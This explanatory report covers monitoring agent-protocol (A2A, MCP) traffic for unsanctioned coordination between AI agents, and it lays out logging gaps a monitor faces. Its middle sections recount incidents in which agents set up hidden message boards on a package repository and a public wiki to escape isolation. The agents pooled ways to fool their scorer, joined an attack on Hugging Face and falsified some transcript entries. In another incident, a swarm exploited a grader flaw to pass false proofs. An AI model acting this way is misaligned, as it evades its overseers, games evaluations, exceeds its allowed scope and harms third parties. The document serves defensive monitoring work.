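# Monitoring agent-to-agent protocol traffic for unsanctioned coordination and spread

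## What are agent protocols, and when is coordination between agents unsanctioned?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to act towards a goal. It might search a database, send a message or pay a bill, then look at the result and pick the next step. Companies now run several agents side by side, and some have begun to let their agents hand work to agents at other companies. The agents communicate using shared standards called agent protocols. Monitoring that traffic means recording who sent what to whom and searching the records for coordination that nobody authorised, where one agent draws another into a side activity, gives it orders, or spreads copies of a message or of itself. Incidents in 2026 made this previously hypothetical risk a practical concern.

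Within one company, an orchestrator (a program or agent) usually splits a goal into subtasks, assigns them to specialised agents and tracks the results. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a lender in which one agent extracts an applicant's data from loan documents, another computes a preliminary credit score, and others check the output. The paper's design includes a "policy unit", which sets the rules and limits for each agent's work and is one of the few places in such a system where someone writes down what agents are permitted to do.

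The main argument for common protocols is that they reduce the amount of connecting code. Without a standard, every pairing of a model with an outside system needs its own code, so n models and m systems need n × m pieces. *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, an article on the Japanese trade site @IT, explains that the number falls towards n + m if each side supports one shared standard. For ten models and fifty systems, that is 60 pieces of code instead of 500.

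### MCP and A2A

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Agents use it to call tools and read data through a server, which might provide access to a calendar, a code repository or a customer database. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes the protocol's original setting as a single AI application talking to a server process on the same machine. MCP has since grown into a protocol for large networks, and its July 2026 revision dropped the standing session between client and server, so each request is now sent independently.

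*The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main MCP software kits. Automated builds inflate download counts, so counts of actual calls are a better measure of use, though they are less complete. Pinterest counts roughly 66,000 uses of its MCP tools a month, according to @IT, which is already far more than a person could read. A later article on the same site, *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート、エンジニアに問われる“5つの領域”*, reports more than a million MCP calls in a single month at the email service Resend. It also reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls in August 2026 as in January, though this ratio does not show how many calls they made.

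Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) on 9 April 2025 for connecting agents to each other. An A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a document listing its name, skills, address and login requirements. As Rijo (2026) describes in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, a client, which is an agent or an application acting for a user, reads the card, logs in and sends a message. The remote agent either answers at once or opens a task that the client can follow to completion, and it can pause the task to ask for missing information. The client receives the remote agent's output but cannot see its reasoning, memory or tools.

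Google's *How A2A is Building a World of Collaborative Agents* argues that ordinary programming interfaces are too rigid and deterministic for agents, which make decisions as they go. In its example, a researcher's assistant hands a protein sequence to a specialist agent called Foldrun, which chooses among several structure-prediction models depending on the molecule.

The companies that started the two protocols have since handed them over to foundations. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025, and IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August. A2A's first stable version followed in March 2026. Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation. A2A joined the same body in August 2026, according to its announcement, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*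 (2026). A steering committee with members from eight organisations runs A2A. A post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *[A2A 알아보기 1편] A2A 프로토콜* (2026), lists them as AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM Research, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. MCP's core maintainers help decide which proposals enter its specification.

In autumn 2026, agent protocols changed more in schedule than in substance. On 11 November, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) moved MCP to two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. The announcement does not change MCP's messages, so monitoring software does not need to be rewritten for it. According to Rijo, A2A was at version 1.0.1 in November, with 1.1 at the release-candidate stage. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* describes another forthcoming standard, the Personal Agent Protocol, for consumers'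 agents that deal with businesses. The partners developing it had not yet published its first specification.

The amount of A2A traffic is harder to determine. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts supporters, which rose from more than 50 to more than 150 in a year, but an organisation can support the protocol without sending any messages over it. A2A has been deployed, for example by Huawei, which uses it between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and agents inside individual apps. But Mynavi News' *三菱総合研究所、AIエージェント同士が自律取引する「A2A経済」を提言* (2026) reports that the Mitsubishi Research Institute, a Japanese think tank, judged in October 2026 that organisations use agents mainly internally and that trade between companies' agents is still to come. Traffic between companies is probably the smaller part for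 now, but it is also where permission gets complicated.

### An invoice check between two companies

For example, a manufacturer might receive an invoice from a supplier. The manufacturer's purchasing agent reads the Agent Card of the supplier's agent and asks it over A2A to check whether the invoice matches the supplier's own record of the order. The supplier's agent accepts the task, queries the supplier's invoice database over MCP and returns an answer.

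The exchange involves two agents, a database behind an MCP server, and two principals. A principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. Here, the manufacturer is the purchasing agent's principal and the supplier is the other agent's. A task's delegation chain is the sequence of agents it passes through. If the supplier's agent asked a haulier's agent to confirm the delivery, that would add a third agent to the chain and make the haulier a third principal, and the manufacturer might not learn of either.

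Each of these systems can keep a log, a time-stamped record of the events it handles. A trace joins log records from several systems by a shared identifier, so an investigator can follow one invoice check from start to finish. An analyst compares new behaviour with a baseline, which is a record of normal behaviour, for example forty invoice checks a day with one or two database queries each.

### Why MCP traffic can also be traffic between agents

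The division of the invoice check into an A2A half and an MCP half may not hold in practice, because a developer can put an agent behind an MCP tool. The official guidance, A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP*, recommends "MCP for tools and A2A for agents" because a tool typically takes structured input and performs a specific function, but this is only advice to developers. Suppose the supplier offers an MCP tool for checking invoices, and the server behind it passes each request to a language model that plans, searches and writes a reply. The purchasing agent then delegates work to another agent by making what looks like a plain tool call.

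IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, has published reference designs for agents that buy and sell advertising space. According to Rijo, these designs use MCP as the primary route and A2A for conversational queries, so a team that monitored only A2A would miss the primary route.

Two agents can also pass information through a shared server without messaging each other. For example, the purchasing agent saves a note in a document store, and an agent from another department opens it an hour later. The server logs two ordinary tool calls, and no record shows a message between the agents. To link the calls, a monitor has to know what the agents wrote and read, or at least that they both touched the same document.

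### Authority, not harm

Joint activity by agents is unsanctioned coordination when none of the responsible principals authorised it, whether or not it does harm. The responsible principals are those the participating agents act for, which in the invoice case are the manufacturer and the supplier.

Defining unsanctioned coordination by authority has the practical advantage that somebody can, in principle, test for it at the time of the exchange, by comparing what the agents are doing with what their principals allowed. Harm is a more intuitive criterion, but it tends to show late and may depend on luck. If the purchasing agent and the supplier's agent settle into skipping the check on every invoice below a certain sum, this might save both firms money for a year. It would still be unsanctioned, because neither firm knew of the arrangement and so neither could agree or object to it.

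This definition excludes some harmful behavior. If two rival suppliers order their agents to fix prices, the agents' coordination is sanctioned, even though it is illegal in most places. The Mitsubishi Research Institute lists collusion between agents among the risks of a multi-agent economy, but the definition covers only collusion that the principals did not order. The definition also excludes fraud in which a supplier's staff tell its agent to deceive the purchasing agent. Such a fraud could produce the same traffic as a deception that the supplier's agent began on its own, so someone reading the logs may need outside evidence of an order to tell them apart.

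A more basic difficulty is that principals rarely spell out what they permit. Adimulam and colleagues use an orchestrator to supervise A2A exchanges and enforce policy, which is reasonable inside one company, but the manufacturer and the supplier share no orchestrator. A2A did not initially fill this gap. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) listed "delegated agent authority" and governance policy among the topics for further standards that would complement the protocol. A successful login establishes that an agent may connect, but it does not authorize everything the agent then requests.

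### Recruiting, instructing and two kinds of copying

Recruiting means getting another agent to join an activity outside the task its principal gave it. The supplier's agent would be recruiting if, during the invoice check, it persuaded the purchasing agent to help collect rival suppliers' price lists.

Instructing means sending another agent directions that it follows even though the sender has no authority to give them. Agents using A2A routinely send each other authorized directions, as when a purchasing agent tells a supplier's agent to check an invoice. But if the supplier's agent includes a line in its reply telling the purchasing agent to approve the supplier's next ten invoices unread, and the purchasing agent does so, the supplier's agent has instructed it. If the purchasing agent ignores the line, the attempt has failed, but a security team would still want to know about it. This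 example involves no recruiting, because approving invoices is already the purchasing agent's job. An agent can also recruit another without giving orders, by asking politely or offering help in return.

The word "spread" tends to blur two kinds of copying. In message copying, text causes each agent that receives it to pass it on. For example, a sentence in the supplier's reply might lead the purchasing agent to repeat it in enquiries to other suppliers, whose agents then repeat it to their own customers. More agents receive the text, but the number of running agents stays the same. In agent copying, an agent starts new instances of itself or of another agent, which increases the number of running agents, and each new one needs somewhere to run.

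Instructing is unauthorized by definition, but copying can be legitimate. For example, a company may want its agents to forward a notice about a changed bank account, and orchestrators routinely start subagents. Evidence of copying therefore doesn't show whether anyone permitted it.

### Hard cases

An agent that gets stuck on its assigned task may ask for help from an agent that is not on its approved list. For example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent might need an exchange rate and ask a public currency agent that answers anyone. The purchasing agent has not recruited the currency agent, whose principal deployed it to answer such requests. If the manufacturer meant the list as a set of suggestions, nothing is wrong. If it meant the list as a limit, the purchasing agent has breached policy, but this is strictly not unsanctioned coordination, because the currency agent's principal authorised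 its part. Suppose instead that the purchasing agent pulls the manufacturer's payroll agent away from the payroll to look up exchange rates. This is recruiting, even if the motive is innocent, because the payroll agent's principal never gave it that work and no other principal is involved. An alarm on every contact with an unlisted agent would catch both cases, and telling them apart would require knowing the helper's task as well as the list.

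Or suppose an orchestrator starts fifty subagents at the end of the month, when the company expected five. Mechanically, this is agent copying, and a tenfold jump over the baseline deserves a look. But expecting five subagents doesn't by itself limit the orchestrator to five. Adimulam and colleagues describe control software that allocates resources dynamically, with worker agents often running in parallel, and such a system could start fifty subagents by design in a heavy month. If the company had set a cap of five, the other forty-five would lack authority even if they all did honest work on invoices. If nobody had set a limit, a reviewer would need to find out what the extra subagents were doing, because checking invoices is within the purpose of the job and unrelated work is not.

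The hardest case to classify is a useful fact that nobody forbade two agents to share. Along with its answer, the supplier's agent mentions that invoices from one warehouse always carry an outdated tax code. No one told it to say so, but principals authorize whole tasks rather than individual sentences, and a remark that helps with checking an invoice is part of that task. By contrast, two purchasing agents from competing manufacturers might leave each other notes on a shared server about how far the supplier will drop its prices. The notes may be accurate, and no written rule may mention them. Yet neither company gave its agent the job of trading bargaining information with a competitor, so once the agents start to negotiate based on the notes, they are coordinating without sanction. A single remark that changes nothing is hardly joint activity. The definition leaves a grey area between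 that remark and a regular exchange of notes, and the best practical test is probably whether the agent that received the information acted differently because of it.

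## Have AI agents coordinated without permission?

AI agents have coordinated without permission at least once on a large scale. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep apart. Its instructions limited each agent to one specific weakness in a practice target. The agents set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

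Outside researchers Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt wrote the fullest account of what the agents did together, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They reconstructed events from the board's messages and from transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning step by step. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August, and that report is the main source for what happened before July.

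### From a missing file to a message board

The first board appeared in May, during training. On the 12th, an agent needed a protein database file for a task but couldn't reach it. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory, the repository from which OpenAI's agents fetched software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, other agents had begun to find notes like this one and add their own. The login OpenAI gave them for fetching packages also let them leave files, so none of them had to break into anything.

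In early July, heavy agent traffic knocked the repository offline. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests the next day. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were leaving each other messages again. At about 23:00 UTC, one of them opened what became the main board.

Training may explain why the boards came back so quickly. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and it later found that some models had carried the habit over to improvised channels, where training then reinforced it. In one training run behind the model that drove the July attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. That model had also trained while the earlier board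 existed. If OpenAI's explanation is right, erasing the messages left the habit in place. The habit would then pass from one generation of agents to the next through training rather than through copied messages or copied agents, and no log of messages would show it.

Impossible tasks were the other main cause. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's internal evaluations. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to end up on the board. An agent that named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, opened the main board. It had concluded that the task couldn't be done and had noticed other agents using the same repository. In its first message, it asked them for ideas.

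### Requests, findings and a coordinator

Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Questions and requests were very common on the first evening, but shared findings soon outnumbered them. Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages from 7 to 13 July by wording and counted about 37,000 that shared information or ideas, 19,000 questions or requests, and fewer than 4,000 that coordinated work. Many of the messages read like posts on an ordinary help forum. In one exchange, an agent asked another for a piece of software. The second agent didn't have it and offered to review the first agent's work instead.

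Many of these agents had a task they couldn't solve, so they looked for a general way to fool the scorer, the program that would grade them. They had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check how they reached their answers. A large part of their joint effort went into getting around this check, which OpenAI had not switched on.

About ten hours after the board opened, a second agent with the founder's task arrived, with a much larger computing budget. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. The founder sent it a file of notes, and PHASEONE[big] took over the research. In its reasoning, it complained of "too many duplicate efforts". It began assigning work to particular agents and eventually sent hundreds of assignments. During its active periods, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board.

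The agents that accepted this work often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. No principal had authorised the first step in this delegation chain. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be from about 15% to 50%. The other 90% of assignments came from elsewhere, so removing this one coordinator would probably not have stopped the board.

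PHASEONE[big] also assigned some long-running agents to find agents with little budget left and recruit them to run experiments that could ruin their own chances but give the others information. When one volunteer tried to put off its experiment, another agent replied that the volunteer had no score left to lose, that the result would save hundreds, and "please honor commit". The volunteer appears to have gone ahead.

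The agents also developed working rules. They claimed ownership of shared files, announced holds and invited vetoes, though the invitations were not always serious. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. Some conventions caught on only at the second attempt. An agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but no other agent wrote to it. Another agent had the same idea the next day, apparently independently, and others copied it.

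### How 700 agents joined the attack

The attack also started with a request. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that looked useful, and it asked on the board whether anyone had a login. The next morning, another agent found working logins exposed on the internet and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to get data out of the company's servers. Another agent repeated the result and posted it. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in.

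The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Wijk and colleagues count 533 agents active on the board in this period, over 90% of which joined quickly. Agents that first found the board during the attack joined very quickly.

Most of the agents probably joined because what they read on the board looked useful to them, rather than because they were ordered to. The investigators had a language model tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one tag per agent. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as helping their peers. The investigators didn't check these tags in detail, but the gap between 97 and 25 is large. A monitor that searched only for commands would therefore have missed most of the recruitment.

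The two reports differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal test answers. Wijk and colleagues think information about the scorer mattered more. Their model classified it as the main motive for around 60% of the agents in the same sample, and answers as the main motive for roughly 30%, though they concede that the two motives are hard to separate. The attack was outside the agents' tasks under either motive.

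Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Objections could work. One agent asked the board whether it might email a dataset's owner to request access, and dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Such objections were rare. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none in which an agent did so.

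Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators suspect an outside process killed them but could not establish which one. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Recruitment without agent copying

All of this was unsanctioned coordination, and it is easy to classify because the agents had a single principal, OpenAI, which had meant to isolate them from one another. It clearly involved recruiting, and it involved instructing too, since PHASEONE[big] had no authority over the agents that carried out its assignments. An OpenAI researcher pointed out to the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have mistaken messages from other agents for legitimate instructions. That could explain why they complied, but it doesn't give the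 sender authority.

The evidence for message copying is weaker. Agents often tested a technique they had read about and then posted their own version, so techniques spread from agent to agent. But many agents only used the techniques they found, which is not message copying in the strict sense.

All of the roughly 1,200 participants on the board came from test runs that OpenAI's researchers had started, not from agents copying themselves. Participation grew because agents already running found the board and because the researchers launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. Even the handover from PHASEONE10841 to PHASEONE[big], which looks a little like reproduction, was a transfer of notes to an agent that OpenAI had started separately.

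### How far to trust the reconstruction

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. Their agreement with OpenAI covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data dates from 7 July or later. The account of how the habit arose in May therefore relies entirely on what OpenAI said.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI also limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so many of the other quotations are paraphrases. They say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

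The records look fairly complete. The investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts covered only around 30% of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. To check the full set of about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and matched 99 to an agent in the set. They estimate that the set covers a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small test.

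GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, did most of the reading. The investigators had little choice given the volume, but they caught the model making errors and often adopting the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They warn that it may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. The count of 1,200 participants is firmer than the count of 700 attackers or the tags for motives, which depend on the model's judgement, because it can be checked with a simple text search for agents that touched the board.

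### DeepMind's hundred agents

Google DeepMind also ran a swarm of agents, but it had given them permission to talk. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues described the swarm in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published on 3 September 2026, according to the technology site tbreak. The team gave 100 agents running the Gemini 3.1 Pro model 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

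In *Import AI 472*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark (2026) lists three approved channels: a public bulletin board, private messages, and a shared library that stored every successful proof. The agents were told that proofs must be genuine and that attempts to bypass the checks would earn no credit.

The agents solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them, prover-theta, found a flaw in the grader that let false proofs pass, and within 27 minutes the swarm had "solved" the other 34. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the exploit spread mostly through the library. The platform added every accepted proof to it automatically, so agents looking for good techniques found the false proofs and worked out the exploit from them. Agents also spread it by messaging each other.

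DeepMind's researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Agents out of 100 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the flaw despite the ban |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and raised objections |
| Unaware | 62 | Never noticed the flaw |

The headline figure of 14% arguably understates how readily the agents cheated. Only 38 agents noticed the flaw, and 14 of them (37%) cheated.

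The agents that gave in to cheating had an incentive, because each problem went to whichever agent submitted a proof first. Honest agents were losing problems to cheating agents while still working on them. One agent saw others cheat without being punished and concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

The objectors warned others privately and on the public board, and some stopped working in protest. Several also filed complaints through a feedback channel that the agents believed reached the organisers. Nobody monitored that channel during the run, according to passages of the paper that skybrian posted on the discussion site Tildes under the title *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*. The researchers read the complaints afterwards.

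This contrasts with the OpenAI case, where more than 90% of the agents on the board joined the attack. One likely reason is that DeepMind's agents were competing. Every false proof took a problem away from an honest agent, whereas a discovery on the OpenAI board seemed likely to help every agent there. The models also differed, and OpenAI had trained the model chiefly responsible for the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

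DeepMind's case is also harder to fit to the definition of unsanctioned coordination. The researchers had authorised the communication but not the cheating, and the cheating agents were largely racing each other rather than working together. An agent that used a message to draw another into cheating was recruiting, but most of the spread seems to have been imitation. The case is closer to message copying than the OpenAI one, because every agent that succeeded with the trick added another example to the library for others to find. However, the platform published the examples, and most agents never adopted the trick. There is no sign of instructing among the cheating agents, or of agent copying, since the researchers had started all 100 agents.

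The experiment was limited to one model, one flaw and a rule that rewarded speed. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred across independent runs, but the counts above describe a single run. The groups also overlapped, as some of the converts reported the flaw and proposed fixes. One objector guessed that it was in a test, so these agents might behave differently in ordinary work.

According to The Indian Express, the paper argues that companies should give agents attractive, monitored channels, because agents without legitimate channels will set up back-channels. Providing monitored channels is reasonable, but every agent in the experiment had approved channels, so the experiment doesn't show what agents do without them. The evidence for back-channels comes from incidents like OpenAI's. Some agents did spot the fraud through the open channels, but the fraud continued, partly because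 no human was reading their complaints.

### The German wiki

Other OpenAI agents used a public website as a message board. Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents, and described them in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Willison (2026) summarises their report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* and notes that the team also published its data.

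The site was DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers. The agents had timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web, and OpenAI had meant them to read web pages but not write to them. Clark quotes the researchers describing agents asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions. Posting began on 24 May and rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. It stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief burst at the start of July. When a moderator began deleting pages, agents made backup copies.

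Published counts differ. Reuters, which saw the report before publication, reports more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) counts about 18,000 posts across all the sites the researchers examined, roughly 17,000 of them suspected agent edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages on DseWiki alone, under 3,700 names the agents had given themselves. The number of agents could be quite different from 3,700, since one agent can use several names.

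At first, the evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was largely their own descriptions of themselves. The company has since acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident", and a spokesperson told Reuters that it was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. It is still unclear how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught later agents where to look, which would fit OpenAI's explanation for the Artifactory boards.

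The posts show recruiting, because agents drew others into pooling answers when each was supposed to do its own task. They are weaker evidence of instructing. A post can contain directions, but only a transcript would show that another agent followed them, and the researchers worked from what agents had left on public websites. The agents made the backup copies to save pages from deletion, so these are not message copying in the strict sense. The published accounts contain no evidence of agent copying.

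The known posts may be only part of the total. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites, and Axios's *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding new ones.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, mentions two other incidents about which far less detail has been published. In one, Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. In the other, a hacking group split an attack among subagents to get past a model's safeguards. The first would count as unsanctioned coordination unless a principal had ordered it. The second would not, however harmful it was, because the hackers were the agents' principals and had ordered the attack.

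## What do A2A and MCP record about an exchange?

A2A and MCP define what agents and servers send one another, but neither protocol keeps a log. A record exists only if a participant stores the traffic or if it passes through a gateway, which is a server that checks and logs agent traffic. Such a record doesn't contain the agents' step-by-step reasoning, which the investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face were able to read.

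The A2A and MCP specifications use MUST for requirements, SHOULD for recommendations that developers can depart from for good reason, and MAY for options. A monitor can rely on a field being present only if a MUST covers it.

### An A2A exchange from discovery to completion

A guide by the Agentic AI Foundation reduces A2A to four objects: the Agent Card, the message, the task and the artifact. The invoice check between the manufacturer and the supplier uses all four.

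An exchange starts with discovery, when the purchasing agent fetches the Agent Card of the supplier's agent from a standard location on the supplier's server. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* (version 1.0) requires a card to give the agent's name, description, version, skills and address, but naming the organisation behind the agent is optional. The supplier writes the card itself, and Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *A2ABREAK*, a security analysis of the protocol, that A2A has no way to verify the skills listed. A monitor can still use the card as a record of what the agent offered to do. If a card lists only invoice checks and the agent starts receiving requests for price lists, a reviewer can spot the mismatch.

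Two agents may have communicated even if the monitor sees no card request. A client can reuse a saved card, and Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) shows developers how to connect to a known address without fetching one. Agents can also offer a longer card after login, and its contents can differ by caller, so the monitor needs the copy that the purchasing agent received.

The purchasing agent gets its login credentials outside A2A and sends them in the headers of every request. The message has no field for the sender's name. Its "role" field is "user" for anything the client sends and "agent" for anything the server sends back, so the purchasing agent's messages are labeled "user" even if no human ever saw them. An archive of messages without the matching login records doesn't show who sent them.

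Each login also covers only one step of a delegation chain. The supplier's agent logs in as itself when it asks the haulier's agent to confirm the delivery. Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A doesn't pass on the identity of the original principal, so the haulier's log would contain the supplier's identity but not the manufacturer's. They used a language model to help search the specification, and experts rejected about a quarter of the problems it flagged. This finding is easy to check, though, because the specification says that it leaves identity to the layer beneath A2A.

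The first message must have an ID, a role and at least one part, which can be text, a file, structured data or a link. If the part is a link, the stored message shows where a file was but not what it contained. Messages have no time field, so whoever logs them has to add the time. If the supplier's agent answers directly, there is no task to look up later.

If the supplier's agent opens a task, its server must create a unique task ID. The task then moves through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed". Separate states show whether a paused agent is waiting for information or for permission. A "rejected" state means the agent declined the work. A run of rejections might be a sign that someone is asking an agent to do things outside its job.

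The task ID is the most reliable way to link the records of one piece of work, but it is valid only at the server that issued it. When the supplier's agent sends a request to the haulier's agent, the haulier's server issues a new ID, and A2A tasks have no field for a parent task.

A context identifier groups several tasks and messages into one conversation. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for the A2A objects, messages from the server must carry it, but messages from the client need not. In an example from the A2A Project's documentation, a traveller's client asks for a spa reservation to go with a hotel booking from an earlier task. The client can name the earlier output it means, but if it doesn't, the serving agent infers which one. The log might then show a request to add something without showing what the agent added it to.

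Lotfi and colleagues also found that A2A does not tie a context to the client that started it, so one logged-in client could add tasks to another client's context. Two tasks with the same context identifier are probably related, but different clients may have sent them.

A client can follow a task by asking for its status repeatedly, keeping a connection open, or giving the server an address for push notifications, which the server sends when the task changes. In the specification's example, a server accepts a request for a quarterly sales report at 11:00 and sends a notification at 18:30. The notification contains the task ID, the context identifier and the new status, but not the original request. A monitor that hadn't stored the task ID that morning couldn't link this incoming message to the request. The notification address is also worth logging so that a reviewer can check whether it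 belongs to the client.

Agents using A2A should return a completed task's results as artifacts, meaning outputs such as documents or data, and use messages for requests, questions and progress reports. This division is only recommended, so a monitor looking for unauthorised instructions in a reply has to read both artifacts and messages. Once a task has ended, the server accepts no more messages for it, and any follow-up appears as a new task.

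Someone investigating the exchange months later may be unable to recover all of it from the supplier's server. A task can include a history of its messages, but the serving agent decides which messages to keep, and the history may omit those sent before the task opened. Version 1.0 added an operation for listing tasks, which the Agentic AI Foundation compares to an operations console. The operation returns only the tasks that the caller may see and leaves out artifacts unless the caller asks for them. These task records are useful for running a service but are a poor substitute for a log, because the agent under investigation might have chosen which messages to keep.

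### What the July 2026 revision of MCP changed

MCP exchanges are simpler than A2A exchanges. The client, the software running the agent, asks a server for a list of its tools, then calls one by name with arguments such as an invoice number. The server returns a result. A monitor can see from the list what the agent could have done with that server, and from the calls what it tried to do.

The 28 July 2026 revision of MCP made single calls easier to log but whole conversations harder to reconstruct. Under the previous version, a client calling over HTTP, the standard protocol of the web, first exchanged version numbers and capabilities with the server in a handshake. The server then issued a session ID, which the client included in every later request. An investigator could collect all the calls in a session by searching for its ID.

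The revision removed the handshake and the session, which let operators spread requests across many servers without keeping a shared record of each client. But monitors lost the session ID, which was their simplest way to group calls. The number on each request can't replace it, because many clients can send a request numbered 1.

Every MCP request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities, so a log that starts halfway through a conversation still includes the details that used to come from the handshake. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, clients should also identify themselves on each request, but they don't have to. The identification is only a software name and version, such as "my-app 1.0", and a thousand agents could be running the same software.

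Requests over HTTP must now repeat the method and the tool name in their headers, and servers reject any request whose headers and body don't match. A gateway that can decrypt the connection can therefore log that an agent called a tool named "search" without opening the body. The name is useful for monitoring when a tool has one narrow job, but it reveals little when the tool can send any text to anyone. The arguments normally stay in the body, though a server's developer can copy some of them into headers. The header rule doesn't apply to a server that runs on the same machine as the client and communicates with it without HTTP.

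Servers that need to keep state between calls now return an explicit handle. In Jaiswal's example, an agent creates a checkout and receives the basket ID "bsk_8f3a". It passes this ID back when it adds a delivery address and when it confirms the order. A monitor that stores arguments can follow the basket through all three calls.

Handles may also reveal contact between agents. The language model can see a handle and pass it on, which it couldn't do with session data hidden in the transport layer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If an agent confirms an order for a basket it never created, it may well have got the handle from another agent. Each server can choose its own argument names for handles, so the monitor needs to know which arguments to track.

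The revision also deprecated protocol-level Logging, which lets a server send log messages to the client. The feature still works, and Jaiswal gives 28 July 2027 as its earliest removal date. Until then, servers may send these messages only for requests in which the client asks for them. The suggested replacements are a local server's error output and OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. This is probably an improvement for the server's operator, but the client's operator loses a standard way to receive these messages and would have to arrange access to the new records.

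Several smaller changes complicate counting. If a connection breaks during a call, the client must send the call again under a new number, so one intended action can appear twice. If a server needs more information, it returns a result marked "input_required", and the client repeats the original call with the answer. Clients can also reuse saved tool lists, so a call may appear in a log without an earlier request for the list. Failures are also easy to undercount. OpenObserve, a monitoring software vendor, warns that a failed tool can return what looks like a successful response, with an error flag inside.

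MCP's optional Tasks extension gives long jobs a stable task ID, which a monitor can use much as it would use A2A's. The revision dropped the operation for listing all these tasks because, without sessions, a server can't safely limit the list to one client's tasks.

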